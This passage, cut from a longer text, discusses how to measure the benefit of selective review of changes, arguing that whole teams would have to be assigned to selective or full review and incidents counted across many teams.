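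This design would also miss the main expected benefit of selective review, which is that reviewers who skip safe changes have more time for dangerous ones. That benefit would appear in changes outside the experiment. To measure it, a company would have to assign whole teams to selective or full review and count the incidents from all their changes. It would need many teams because teams differ in many ways.
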